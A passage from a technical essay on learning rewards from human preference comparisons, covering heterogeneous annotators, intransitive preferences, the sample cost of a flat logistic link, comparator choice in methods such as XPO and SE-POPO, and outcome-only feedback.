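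Most groups were small, and many subjects failed checks of attention and understanding. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment. The training exclusions were nine people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only one from the regret group. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and annotators on a real project may be harder to influence.

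The choice between these models currently matters less for language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training uses comparisons of single responses, for which the differences largely disappear.

### Customers who want different things

Now suppose that the firm asks its customers to choose between delivery at six in the morning and delivery at noon. For 70% of them, the early slot is better by 1. It wakes up the other 30%, for whom it is worse by 10. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so noon is much better overall. If each customer answers through the logistic link, the early slot wins with probability

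0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 0.512.

A reward fitted to the pooled answers puts the early slot ahead by ln(0.512/0.488), or about 0.05. This has the wrong sign, and more answers would only make the firm more confident in the error. A search for a von Neumann winner would also pick the early slot, since it wins more than half the time.

This is an instance of an example in *The Sign Estimator* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025). It happens because the link is nearly flat for large differences. A customer who loses 5 already rejects the early slot more than 99% of the time, so doubling the loss hardly changes the answers. With a linear link wide enough for these differences, customers would choose the early slot only 38.5% of the time, and inverting the link would give exactly −2.3.

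Aouad and colleagues also work out which customers most influence the usual fit. If rewards are linear and the feature differences between options follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of the customers' own weights. Each customer's influence on that average is proportional to the average variance of their answers, p(1 − p). For the early slot, that variance is 0.197 for someone in the majority and 0.00005 for someone in the minority, so the people who care most about the slot have the least influence.

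Their sign estimator avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the majorities. It chooses the reward that correctly predicts the most individual answers. This works if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every customer who differs from the average in one direction, another differs equally in the opposite direction. When two options have the same average reward, these differences balance and each option wins half the time. Raising one option's average raises its chance of winning, so the majority always prefers the option with the higher average.

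For linear rewards, the estimator finds the direction of the average weight vector but not its length. The direction alone is enough to rank policies. With n comparisons, the error in the direction shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), so halving the error requires eight times as many comparisons. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so the paper uses a smooth approximation.

Researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", language-model imitations of people who had each answered about 500 survey questions. A model estimated each twin's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers fitted a reward to each twin and averaged the rewards. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard fit was 63° away from the direction of the average reward, and the sign estimator was 41° away. The standard fit ranked the two answers differently from the average reward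 in 12 or 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator did so in about 8%. Sorting the twins into two groups and fitting each group separately also helped, but less than the sign estimator did.

The estimator is somewhat robust to violations of the symmetry assumption, which the twins didn't satisfy. But 41° is a large error, and no people took part. The estimator also fails on the early slot, because most answers favour that slot. Tastes for it are far from symmetric, with 70% of customers 3.3 above the average and 30% 7.7 below it. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that no method can, in general, recover the average from such data.

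Recording who gave each answer provides more information, but the learner can misuse it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) fits one shared reward and a trust value for each expert, which multiplies the reward difference inside the logistic link. An expert who answers at random gets a trust value near zero, and one who is consistently wrong gets a negative value, so the method reverses their answers. Flipping the signs of the reward and all the trust values together changes no prediction, so the method needs most experts to be reliable to find the right sign. In simulations where most were, it found the right sign about 99% of the time.

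This is sensible when experts share a goal and some of them are mistaken or malicious. It would go badly wrong with the firm's customers, because the method would treat the strongest objections to the early slot as the strongest support for it. A reward of +1 for the early slot fits every answer perfectly if the majority has a trust value of 1 and the minority has a trust value of −10.

### How often preferences go round in circles

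*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) provides the classic evidence for cycles in one person's preferences. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the two extremes. A dispatcher might similarly choose the cheaper of two trips unless it arrives more than ten minutes later. If trips A, B and C arrive at 9:00, 9:08 and 9:16, and each is cheaper than the one before, that dispatcher prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

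Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the safest gamble over the riskiest 85% of the time. Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of the eight. He wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all, so these results are weak evidence of how common they are.

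Even the count of five is disputed. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that a corrected version of the test rejected transitivity for only one student, more accurate methods reject it for three, and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against it for six. In four later studies with similar gambles, the Bayesian evidence against transitivity was strong for just over 20% of participants. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit the kind of rule Tversky had in mind.

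Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences. One alternative explanation is that a person's ranking changes from moment to moment but is transitive at each moment. Such a person may not be irrational, but this doesn't help the learner, because someone whose ranking varied over time in the way the ten dispatchers' rankings differ from each other would produce the same cyclic table.

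More recent data suggest that cycles are uncommon in everyday choices. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants gave perfectly transitive answers within every group of budgets. This test is fairly lenient, because coin tosses would give transitive answers for three options three times out of four. Only 26 participants kept the same order when the researchers varied how they transformed the budgets, so a simple reward function may still fit badly. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, but recommends reporting the share of intransitive triplets with any ranking.

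Transitive answers don't guarantee that a reward fits them. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a part that a single score for each option can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part produces cycles only if it is large enough. In the search engine table from the early bandit experiments, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 55% of the time. These preferences are transitive, but with a linear link the closest scores predict 53.3%, 53.3% and 56.7%, an error of 1.7 percentage points on each pair.

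Cycles probably arise more often from pooling different people's comparisons, as with the ten dispatchers, than from individual inconsistency. Pooling three raters is enough to produce a cycle, as in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Screening out inconsistent annotators therefore wouldn't prevent cycles.

### What misfit costs a learner

Shi and colleagues calculate how much a learner loses when people's answers deviate from an ideal oracle by a limited amount. In each of T episodes, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from the ideal probability, but its differences total at most ω over all episodes. Regret here is the loss in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy.

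Their algorithm has regret of order

√(T/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the problem, if the transition probabilities are known. The first term comes from random noise, which more sources reduce. The second comes from misfit, which they don't. If four annotators are each off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 episodes, ω is 100 and the noise term is 50. With 100 annotators the noise term falls to 10, but ω is still 100. If the learner also has to learn the transitions, there is a third term of order √T. Extra annotators don't reduce it either, because their opinions about one trip reveal nothing more about the roads.

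No algorithm can avoid the misfit term. Suppose one of two routes beats the reference 51% of the time and the other 50%, but the annotators decide by coin toss whichever route they see. The coin toss is off by at most one percentage point per episode, so ω is again 100. The learner can't tell which route is better and on average picks the wrong one half the time, for a total loss of 50. A constant error like this adds the same average loss in every episode, however long the learner continues.

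Ignoring the misfit can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic algorithm that treats the pooled answers as accurate has regret of order ω√T. In the example with 10,000 episodes, this is 10,000, as bad as losing every comparison that the best policy would win. Small biases make the wrong options look promising, and the algorithm's optimism makes it keep trying them. Shi and colleagues' own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, so that a biased answer about an unusual trajectory can't shift the estimate too far. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee may fail if that limit is too low.

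The bound is useful only when the misfit is small. An ideal oracle based on the average customer would prefer the early slot 9% of the time, while real customers prefer it 51% of the time. Each comparison adds the difference, 0.42, to ω, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Whether a wrong reward can be good enough

A defender of reductions can reply that the fitted reward doesn't have to describe people accurately, as long as it ranks policies correctly. In the van example, the best policy leads by 0.1, so any reward that is off by less than 0.05 on every trajectory still ranks it first. Much larger errors can also be harmless. A reward learned from regret-based answers, shifted so that on-time delivery is worth 0.5, gives early and late deliveries 0.6 each. That is 0.4 too low for early deliveries and 0.4 too high for late ones, but the errors cancel because jams occur half the time.

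The steering experiments partly support this reply. Training people to use regret in the new game improved the learned policies, even though it didn't bring people's answers closer to the regret model. Training people to use partial return in the original game made their answers fit the partial-return model better but made the policies worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial-return answers. How well a model predicts answers is therefore an unreliable guide to how good the policy will be, so it seems safer to test the policy itself.

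The reply is weakest when people disagree. Every early delivery has the same error in its fitted reward, so the errors don't cancel, and a policy that maximizes this reward will choose the early slot every time. Asking customers how much they mind the early slot would reveal the mistake faster than collecting more pairwise choices from them, since someone who loses 10 accepts that slot only about once in 22,000 answers.

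A reward that ranks policies correctly today may also stop doing so when the environment changes. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 80%, the patient motorway policy is worth 0.36 and the back road 0.5. The reward learned from regret-based answers would still favour the motorway, because it has the old chance of a jam built into it. With a reward for the deliveries themselves, the learner could work out the new best route without asking people for more comparisons.

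## What a flat link function costs

Even if the learner knows the link function and a reward fits people's answers exactly, learning can take very many comparisons, because the logistic link is nearly flat for large differences in reward. P2R's guarantee therefore contains the factor 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the link. In most of the examples so far α was 0.197, but it falls quickly as the reward range R_max grows.

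| R_max | How often the worst option beats the best | α | 1/α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million |

For large ranges α is about e^(−R_max), so each extra point of range multiplies 1/α² by about 7.4. (If the link is perfectly flat for large differences, as with the noiseless oracle, the best policy can be impossible to identify.)

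Under the logistic link, rescaling the rewards changes the preferences, because a difference of 1 always means that the better option wins 73% of the time. With a range of 10, the best option loses to the worst about once in 22,000 comparisons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that such lopsided preferences are common for language models, for example when a question has only one correct answer. Long episodes also widen the range. If each of ten steps earns between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that α can shrink exponentially with the length of the episode.

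### Good options look alike next to a bad one

If three chatbot responses have rewards 0, 9 and 10, the second beats the first 99.988% of the time and the third beats it 99.995% of the time. In 100,000 comparisons each with the first response, the second loses about 12 times and the third about 5 times. Separating the two rates by two standard errors takes about 111,000 comparisons for each response. If the oracle compares the two good responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to put that rate two standard errors above 50%.

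Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor to this effect. The slope that converts errors in win probability into errors in reward depends on which two options the oracle compares. The constant α describes the worst possible pair, which a learner may be able to avoid.

P2R has this problem because its fixed comparator τ₀ comes from a random policy and may be close to the worst possible. As the reinforcement learning algorithm improves, its trajectories move further from τ₀ and onto the flat part of the link, so the comparisons are least informative when the algorithm has to choose between good policies. P-OMLE has the same problem.

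### The noise shrinks with the slope

The factor 1/α² nevertheless overstates the cost. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, which allows for the noisiest possible answers. Where the logistic link is flat, the answers are also very predictable. An answer that favours the first option with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and for the logistic link this is exactly the slope:

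σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)).

Suppose the oracle compares two options n times and their rewards differ by x. The share of wins has a standard error of √(σ′(x)/n). Dividing by the slope gives the standard error of the reward difference,

√(σ′(x)/n) / σ′(x) = 1/√(n σ′(x)).

To bring this down to s, the learner needs n = 1/(s²σ′(x)) answers, which grows like 1/α. If we instead assume the largest possible variance, 1/4, we get 1/(4s²σ′(x)²), which grows like 1/α². For s = 0.1, the two counts are as follows.

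| Reward difference | Answers, using the true variance | Answers, assuming the largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 650 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 570,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 12 billion |

For large differences, nearly all the information comes from the rare losses. An error of 10% in the loss rate shifts the estimated reward by about 0.1, and it takes about 100 losses to measure the rate that accurately. At a difference of 10, collecting 100 losses takes 2.2 million comparisons.

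P2R could benefit from this without changing the method. Setting the number of repeats m with an inequality that accounts for variance makes the total number of comparisons grow like 1/α under the logistic link. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues already have this power in their bound, and they note that an earlier analysis had a factor of 1/α where theirs has its square root. They add that a more refined estimate of the uncertainty can remove the square root from the estimation step, but that it then reappears in the regret. Their advantage over P2R on this factor therefore seems to come from the analysis, not the method.

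The saving depends on people being as predictable as the logistic link implies. Suppose annotators accidentally give the wrong answer 1% of the time. A good response then loses about 1% of its comparisons against a comparator that is 10 worse, almost always by accident. The variance is about 0.01 while the slope is still about 0.000045, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 million answers instead of 2.2 million.

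### Comparing with something closer

Even 2.2 million answers is far too many for one reward difference. In 2023, Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace α, which might remove the exponential dependence on episode length.

A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the learner has responses with rewards 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and measures only the four gaps between neighbours. To estimate the total with a standard error of 0.1, it must estimate each gap with a standard error of 0.05. The slope of the link function at 2.5 is 0.07, so each gap requires 1/(0.05² × 0.07), or about 5,700 answers, and all four require 23,000. This is about 1% of the number for a direct comparison. With the same spacing, a range of 20 would require four times as many answers, so the number of answers grows with the square of the range and not exponentially.

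P2R could use such a chain by replacing τ₀ with better trajectories as the algorithm finds them. It would have to measure the difference between each comparator and the next to keep old labels usable. But the calculation assumes that the intermediate responses are already available, and a proof would have to show that the learner finds them.

A comparator can also be too close in reward to the option it is compared with. If the reward is an unknown weight times a known feature, one answer gives information about the weight proportional to x²σ′(x), where x is the reward difference. This is zero when the options have equal reward and largest when x is about 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time. Uncertainty sampling, a common heuristic that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses as a baseline, selects the pair whose estimated reward difference is closest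 to zero. This keeps comparisons on the steepest part of the link but may use many of them on pairs that hardly differ.

In problems with many steps, the link-free algorithm of Zhang and Ying already has a guarantee that depends on the link's slope at zero, which is 0.25 for the logistic link whatever the reward range. The proof can use this slope once each batch has at least L²H²/σ′(0)² trajectories, where H is the number of steps and L limits how fast the slope changes. For the logistic link and ten steps, that is about 15 trajectories per batch, though people would still have to judge each batch by its average reward.

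### XPO and the open question

Language models made the problem more pressing, because a model can give an enormous number of responses and some are far better than others. Online DPO is a common method that draws both responses from the current policy and refits the policy to the preferences between them. It never deliberately tries unusual responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can fail even with only two possible responses, if the starting model rarely gives the better one. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight 0.01, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best value for 134,000 rounds, and the probability of this doesn't shrink as the penalty gets weaker.

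Their own method, XPO, changes one line of the DPO objective. In each round it collects a preference between a response from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting model. It then refits the policy to all the preferences so far, with a small bonus for making the reference responses less likely. The bonus moves probability towards responses that the starting model seldom gives, unless the collected preferences disfavor them.

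XPO's guarantee covers problems with many steps if the transitions are deterministic, as they are when a language model writes a response one token at a time. But the bound on the final shortfall contains the factor e^(2R_max), so the number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows like e^(4R_max). For R_max = 10 this factor is about 2 × 10^17, far larger than 1/α². Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and observe that all earlier guarantees had it too. Chen and colleagues credit them with posing the open question of whether any efficient method exists for large reward ranges.

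Choosing a comparator involves a tradeoff. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when the penalty is weak, even if the starting model covers the good responses. Their proof therefore uses a fixed comparator, or one that changes slowly, such as a mixture of all past policies. But if the comparator stays fixed while the policy improves, the comparisons end up on the flat part of the link.

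### Replacing the comparator in stages

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, resolves the conflict much as Doubler did for bandits, by keeping the comparator fixed for a long stretch and then replacing it.

1. Use the starting model as the comparator.
2. For T rounds, draw a prompt, compare a response from the current policy with one from the comparator, and refit the policy. The fit favours policies that explain the answers and also have a high predicted win rate against the comparator.
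3. Make the mixture of these T policies the new comparator, and return to step 2.
4. After about R_max stretches, return the last mixture.

The inner loop (step 2), called POPO, bases its bonus on predicted win rates, while XPO is optimistic about rewards. If a response might have a reward of either 10 or 15, optimism about rewards makes it very attractive. Against a comparator with a reward of 0, it would win almost every time in either case, so POPO's bonus does little yet to encourage finding out which reward is right.

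The answers also measure win rates directly, so POPO's guarantee doesn't require dividing by the link function's slope. Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the comparator. With d features and M candidate reward functions, total regret over T rounds is of order √(dT ln M), up to a logarithmic factor, if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak enough.

A small regret of this kind shows that a policy is better than a poor comparator, but not that it is nearly optimal. Suppose the best response has a reward of 10, the first comparator has a reward of 0, and each stretch produces a policy whose win rate against the current comparator is within five percentage points of the best response's. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each policy always gives responses of the same quality. The best response beats the first comparator 99.995% of the time, so the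 first new policy wins at least 94.995% of the time and has a reward of at least 2.9. With that policy as the comparator, the next has a reward of at least 5.9, and the two after that reach at least 8.5 and 9.7.

Once the comparator is good, a lemma converts win rates into rewards. If a response y is at most 1 better than the comparator's response y′, then

r(best) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(best beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

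The proof has three cases.

- If y wins less than 45% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least five percentage points, because the best response wins at least half the time. The right-hand side is then at least R_max, and no reward difference can be larger than that.
- If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least five points, because y wins at most 73% of the time.
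- Otherwise, both comparisons are on the steep part of the link, where the slope is well above 1/20. Dividing by the slope gives the result.

In general, a policy may improve on most prompts and fail on others, which makes the bound much larger than the example suggests. In each stretch, the comparator may fail to improve on an additional share of prompts, of order R_max√(d/T) if we leave out logarithms. After R_max stretches the total share is of order R_max²√(d/T). Each failure can cost up to R_max, so the final shortfall is of order R_max³√(d/T). Setting this equal to ε gives T of order d R_max⁶/ε², and with R_max stretches the total number of comparisons is of order

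d R_max⁷ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors and ln M.

### How much the new bound settles

The exponential factor is therefore not inherent in the Bradley-Terry model, at least under this theorem's assumptions. It is much harder to avoid with a fixed comparator, because the learner has to wait for rare losses.

But R_max⁷ is also large. At R_max = 10 it is 10 million, compared with 485 million for 1/α² and 22,000 for 1/α. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than 1/α² once R_max exceeds about 7, but smaller than 1/α only once R_max exceeds about 22, where the best response would lose to the worst once in a few billion comparisons. So for most realistic ranges, the 1/α factor from a fixed comparator with variance-aware counting is smaller than the factor in SE-POPO's theorem.

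The example above needed only four stretches, which suggests that much of the high power comes from the proof. Lee and colleagues' lower bound of about d²/ε² comparisons doesn't depend on the reward range, so it doesn't show how much of the power is necessary.

The main theorem covers only one-step problems, and Chen and colleagues leave multi-step problems for future work. The theorem also assumes that the win probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This assumption fits awkwardly with the logistic link, because a reward that is linear in some features generally gives a win probability that isn't.

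They do extend the result by replacing d with a coefficient similar to the eluder dimension, but they don't calculate this coefficient for linear rewards, and it could be large. For a linear function passed through a link, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the link's largest and smallest slopes, which would bring back 1/α².

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds to this doubt. It also bounds regret in win rates, but assumes a linear reward and a logistic link. Its algorithm, DEPO, gives a larger bonus to pairs of responses whose features differ in directions that earlier comparisons covered poorly. If the comparisons cover all directions well, the main exploration term in the bound grows like √d instead of d. The bound still has the exponential factor,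 with an exponent proportional to the limit on reward differences. This too may be a weakness of the proof, which uses the link's smallest slope throughout. It is still unclear whether SE-POPO avoids the exponential factor for linear rewards with a logistic link.

### Tests on a language model

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and iterative DPO, a version of online DPO that collects comparisons in large batches. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, for three rounds, with another model as the oracle. The first three columns of results use that oracle as the judge. The last column shows results on the public AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which uses a different judge and adjusts for response length.

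| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | −2.33 | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | −2.09 | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | −2.03 | 92.4% | 40.1% |

SE-POPO comes first in every column, but the gaps on held-out prompts are tiny. Its average reward is 0.3 higher than iterative DPO's, which rose by about 1.3 between the second and third rounds. Zhang and colleagues report the same comparison with margins of error and find win rates of 72.5 ± 0.66 for DPO, 72.9 ± 0.57 for XPO, 73.2 ± 0.54 for POPO and 74.1 ± 0.53 for DEPO. The 0.7 gap between DPO and POPO is smaller than their combined margin of about 0.85.

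The four-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is larger, but Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift win rates on such chat benchmarks by three or four points. Chen and colleagues also tuned the weight of the exploration bonus on AlpacaEval for both XPO and SE-POPO, while DPO has no bonus to tune.

The tested version of SE-POPO also differs from the one in the theorem. It draws both responses from the current policy, uses a simplified bonus, and sets the bonus weight to zero in the third round. A small advantage for this version is therefore weak evidence for the theory, even if the advantage is real.

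Programming problems should be a better test, because a correct program is clearly preferable to a broken one, but POPO had no advantage over XPO on them. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B coding model on comparisons in which the program that passed more tests won. After three rounds, POPO solved 58.2% of the easy problems, 15.0% of the medium ones and 9.2% of the hard ones, while XPO solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. Neither theorem applies to this experiment, because an oracle that counts passed tests gives the same result every time, and the logistic link doesn't describe such an oracle.

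A separate experiment on the choice of comparator is more informative. Chen and colleagues trained the model with iterative DPO in two ways, drawing the second response either from the current policy or from the starting model. They measured win rates against the starting model.

| Second response from | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
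| Current policy | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Starting model | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

(The printed table has the two rewards for round 3 the other way round, but −0.02 matches the main results for a comparator drawn from the current policy.)

In the third round, the average reward rose by 3.3 with the stronger comparator and by 1.5 with the weaker one, as we would expect from a flat link. The final win rates differ by less than two points, probably because the opponent in that evaluation is the weak starting model, so the win rate hides much of the difference in quality.

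Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with DEPO, whose final average reward was 0.21 with the current policy as comparator and −2.63 with the starting model. Both papers list the same rewards for the starting-model comparator, −4.09 and −2.63, so it is safer not to count them as independent experiments. Neither paper tested a comparator that stays fixed for a long stretch and then changes, which is the main idea of SE-POPO.

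## What is lost when only whole trajectories are judged

Most reward-based algorithms, including UCBVI-BF and GOLF, need a reward after every step (per-step feedback). When people compare whole trajectories, P2R can supply only one number per episode (outcome feedback). Wang and colleagues suggest two solutions. The oracle can compare single state-action pairs, so that every step gets its own label, or P2R can wrap an algorithm that learns from one reward per trajectory, such as OMLE. P2R's theorem covers both, but comparing single pairs demands more from people, and learning from one reward per trajectory is a harder problem for the algorithm to solve.

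### Judging single steps

The theorem assumes that people compare state-action pairs by immediate reward alone. All the van's rewards come at the end of the trip, so under this assumption a dispatcher comparing "depot, motorway" with "depot, back road" would pick either with equal probability. A real dispatcher would probably think ahead and prefer the motorway.

Whether thinking ahead does any harm depends on what people report. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study scores that could stand in for per-step rewards. One of them is an action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action and then follow some fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy straight away. Over an episode, a policy's advantages add up, on average, to its own value minus the fixed policy's value. Using them as rewards therefore lowers the value of every policy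 by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. (Regret-based answers worked for the same reason, since minus the regret is the advantage over the best policy.)

The total future reward after an action, its Q-value, is not a safe substitute. Suppose a driver can deliver a parcel now for a reward of 1 or at the next step for 0.9. Delivering now has a Q-value of 1, followed by 0 once the parcel is gone. Waiting has a Q-value of 0.9, and so does delivering at the next step. A learner that adds these up gets 1 for delivering now and 1.8 for waiting, so it waits. People could therefore mislead P2R if they judge each step by how promising the situation looks rather than by how good the decision was.

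### Learning from totals

An algorithm that receives only total rewards has to infer what each step contributed. The earlier example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps has up to 500 unknown step rewards, and each episode gives one equation for the sum of ten of them. With enough varied episodes, a regression can predict the total for any trajectory.

Learning from whole-trajectory feedback takes more episodes, but the increase is polynomial. For tabular MDPs with known transitions, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds on regret of order √(H⁴SAK) over K episodes. In the example, bringing the average shortfall down to 0.1 would take about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants. UCBVI-BF needs about 5 million with per-step rewards, even though it also has to learn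 the transitions. When the transitions are unknown, the paper's upper bound for outcome feedback is √(H⁶S²AK), which gives about 50 billion episodes in the example. The paper's bounds allow an adversary to change the rewards between episodes, so fixed rewards may be easier.

So far the algorithm sees the total as a number. A comparison reveals less, and it's useful to keep the two losses apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) does this by cutting each episode into m equal segments. In one version, the learner sees the sum of the rewards in each segment. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bounds then don't depend on m, so one total per episode is about as good as ten partial totals. In the other version, the learner gets a yes-or-no answer for each segment, with a probability given by the logistic link. Both the upper and lower bounds on regret then contain the factor

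exp(H r_max/(2m)),

where r_max is the largest reward per step. For ten steps and r_max = 1, this factor is 148 for whole episodes, 12 for halves and 1.6 for single steps. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with its square, which is about 22,000 for whole episodes and 2.7 for single steps.

The figure of 22,000 is the same as the earlier value of 1/α for a reward range of 10. The exponential loss therefore comes from the flat link, and outcome feedback matters only because longer segments have a wider range of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence on segment length for larger problems, plus a polynomial term for learning the transitions.

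Asking about shorter segments would keep the answers on the steep part of the link function, but it would bring back the problem of the car that is speeding towards a wall and hasn't hit it yet.

### Fitting rewards and values together

The results on totals so far concern tables and linear functions. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens with general classes of functions, such as neural networks. (They are not the group behind SE-POPO.) They measure the difficulty of the environment by its coverability, a quantity introduced in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022). Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s at step h, and let μ_h be any fixed distribution over state-action pairs. Coverability is

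C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of the largest ratio d_h(s, a)/μ_h(s, a),

where "largest" means over all steps, policies and state-action pairs. It measures how well a single dataset, if we could choose it freely, would cover everything that any policy might do.

At the second step, the van can be in one of four situations: on a clear motorway, waiting in a jam, giving up in a jam, or on the back road. The highest probabilities with which any policy can reach them are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, respectively. These sum to 2.5, and the best μ₂ is proportional to them, so the largest ratio is 2.5. At the first step the largest ratio is only 2, so C_cov = 2.5.

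Coverability is never larger than the number of state-action pairs, and it can be far smaller. If the driver has five actions and can't influence which of a million traffic patterns occurs, C_cov is only 5. Coverability also doesn't depend on the reward.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues repeats three steps.

1. Consider every pair of a candidate value function f and a candidate reward function R. Choose the pair with the highest score, which is λ times the value f promises at the start, minus the Bellman error of f under R, minus the squared error of R's predicted totals.
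2. Let π be the policy that always takes the action with the highest value according to f.
3. For each step h, run one episode that follows π for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. Record the trajectory and its total reward.

The Bellman error measures how consistent f is with R. The value f gives an action should equal the action's reward under R plus the expected value of the next state, and the error adds up the squared differences. The constant λ sets how optimistic the choice is.

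The argument that totals are enough builds on a lemma from Jia and colleagues. Suppose R predicts the totals of past trips almost perfectly. Among trips that pass through the same state halfway, the second half is independent of the first if the driver's choices after that point depend only on the current state. R's error on the first half must then be nearly the same for all these trips, and its error on the second half must nearly cancel it, because otherwise R would get the totals of some combinations of halves badly wrong. The errors also cancel for a new policy that combines familiar steps in a new way, so R's total for that policy is nearly right too. Switching to a fixed policy in step 3 ensures that the second half follows the same rule whichever policy produced the first half.

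If the total reward is between 0 and 1 and the function classes have about d parameters, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy in about

C_cov d H³/ε²

episodes. According to Chen and colleagues, this is within a factor of about H of the guarantee for GOLF with per-step rewards. The eluder dimension does not appear, so the bound can be useful for complicated rewards about which P2R's theorem promises very little.

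The guarantee requires that the classes contain the true value and reward functions, and that a helper class can represent the result of a one-step lookahead from any candidate. The search in the first step has no known efficient method in general.

If transitions are deterministic, as when a language model writes one token at a time, a simpler version of the algorithm is enough. The reward of a step then equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so every value function implies a total reward for every trajectory, and the algorithm can fit value functions directly to the observed totals. It needs no reward class or helper class, and runs one episode per round instead of H. The bound on the number of episodes has H⁴ in place of H³ and uses a slightly different measure of coverability.

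### From totals to comparisons

Chen and colleagues extend the algorithm to preferences by comparing each trajectory from step 3 with one from the reference policy. They replace the squared error of the totals with a logistic likelihood, and subtract the reference policy's estimated reward from the promised value to cancel the unknown constant. The bound is again of order C_cov d H³/ε², which they describe as the same statistical efficiency.

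This leaves out a constant that depends on the link. They multiply the reward difference by a parameter β inside the logistic link, so with totals between 0 and 1, β plays the role of R_max. In the appendix, the constant is

4e^(2β)/β²,

which is about 30 for β = 1, 3,500 for β = 5 and 19 million for β = 10. It is essentially 1/α² again. Like P-OMLE, this method keeps a fixed comparator (here a reference policy) and needs new episodes for every comparison, so a flat link costs it episodes as well as answers.

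### A problem that outcome feedback makes exponentially harder

Chen and colleagues prove, however, that outcome feedback can increase the number of samples needed by far more than a polynomial factor, even with two steps and known transitions.

Take a set of N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, no two of which point in nearly the same direction. One of them, v, is the hidden target. At the first step the learner picks a vector a from the set, and the next state simply records this choice. The second action makes no difference. Write x for the inner product of a and v, which is 1 if a = v and at most 2/3 otherwise. The rewards are

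- first step: (ReLU(x − 2/3) + x + 1)/3
- second step: (1 − x)/3.

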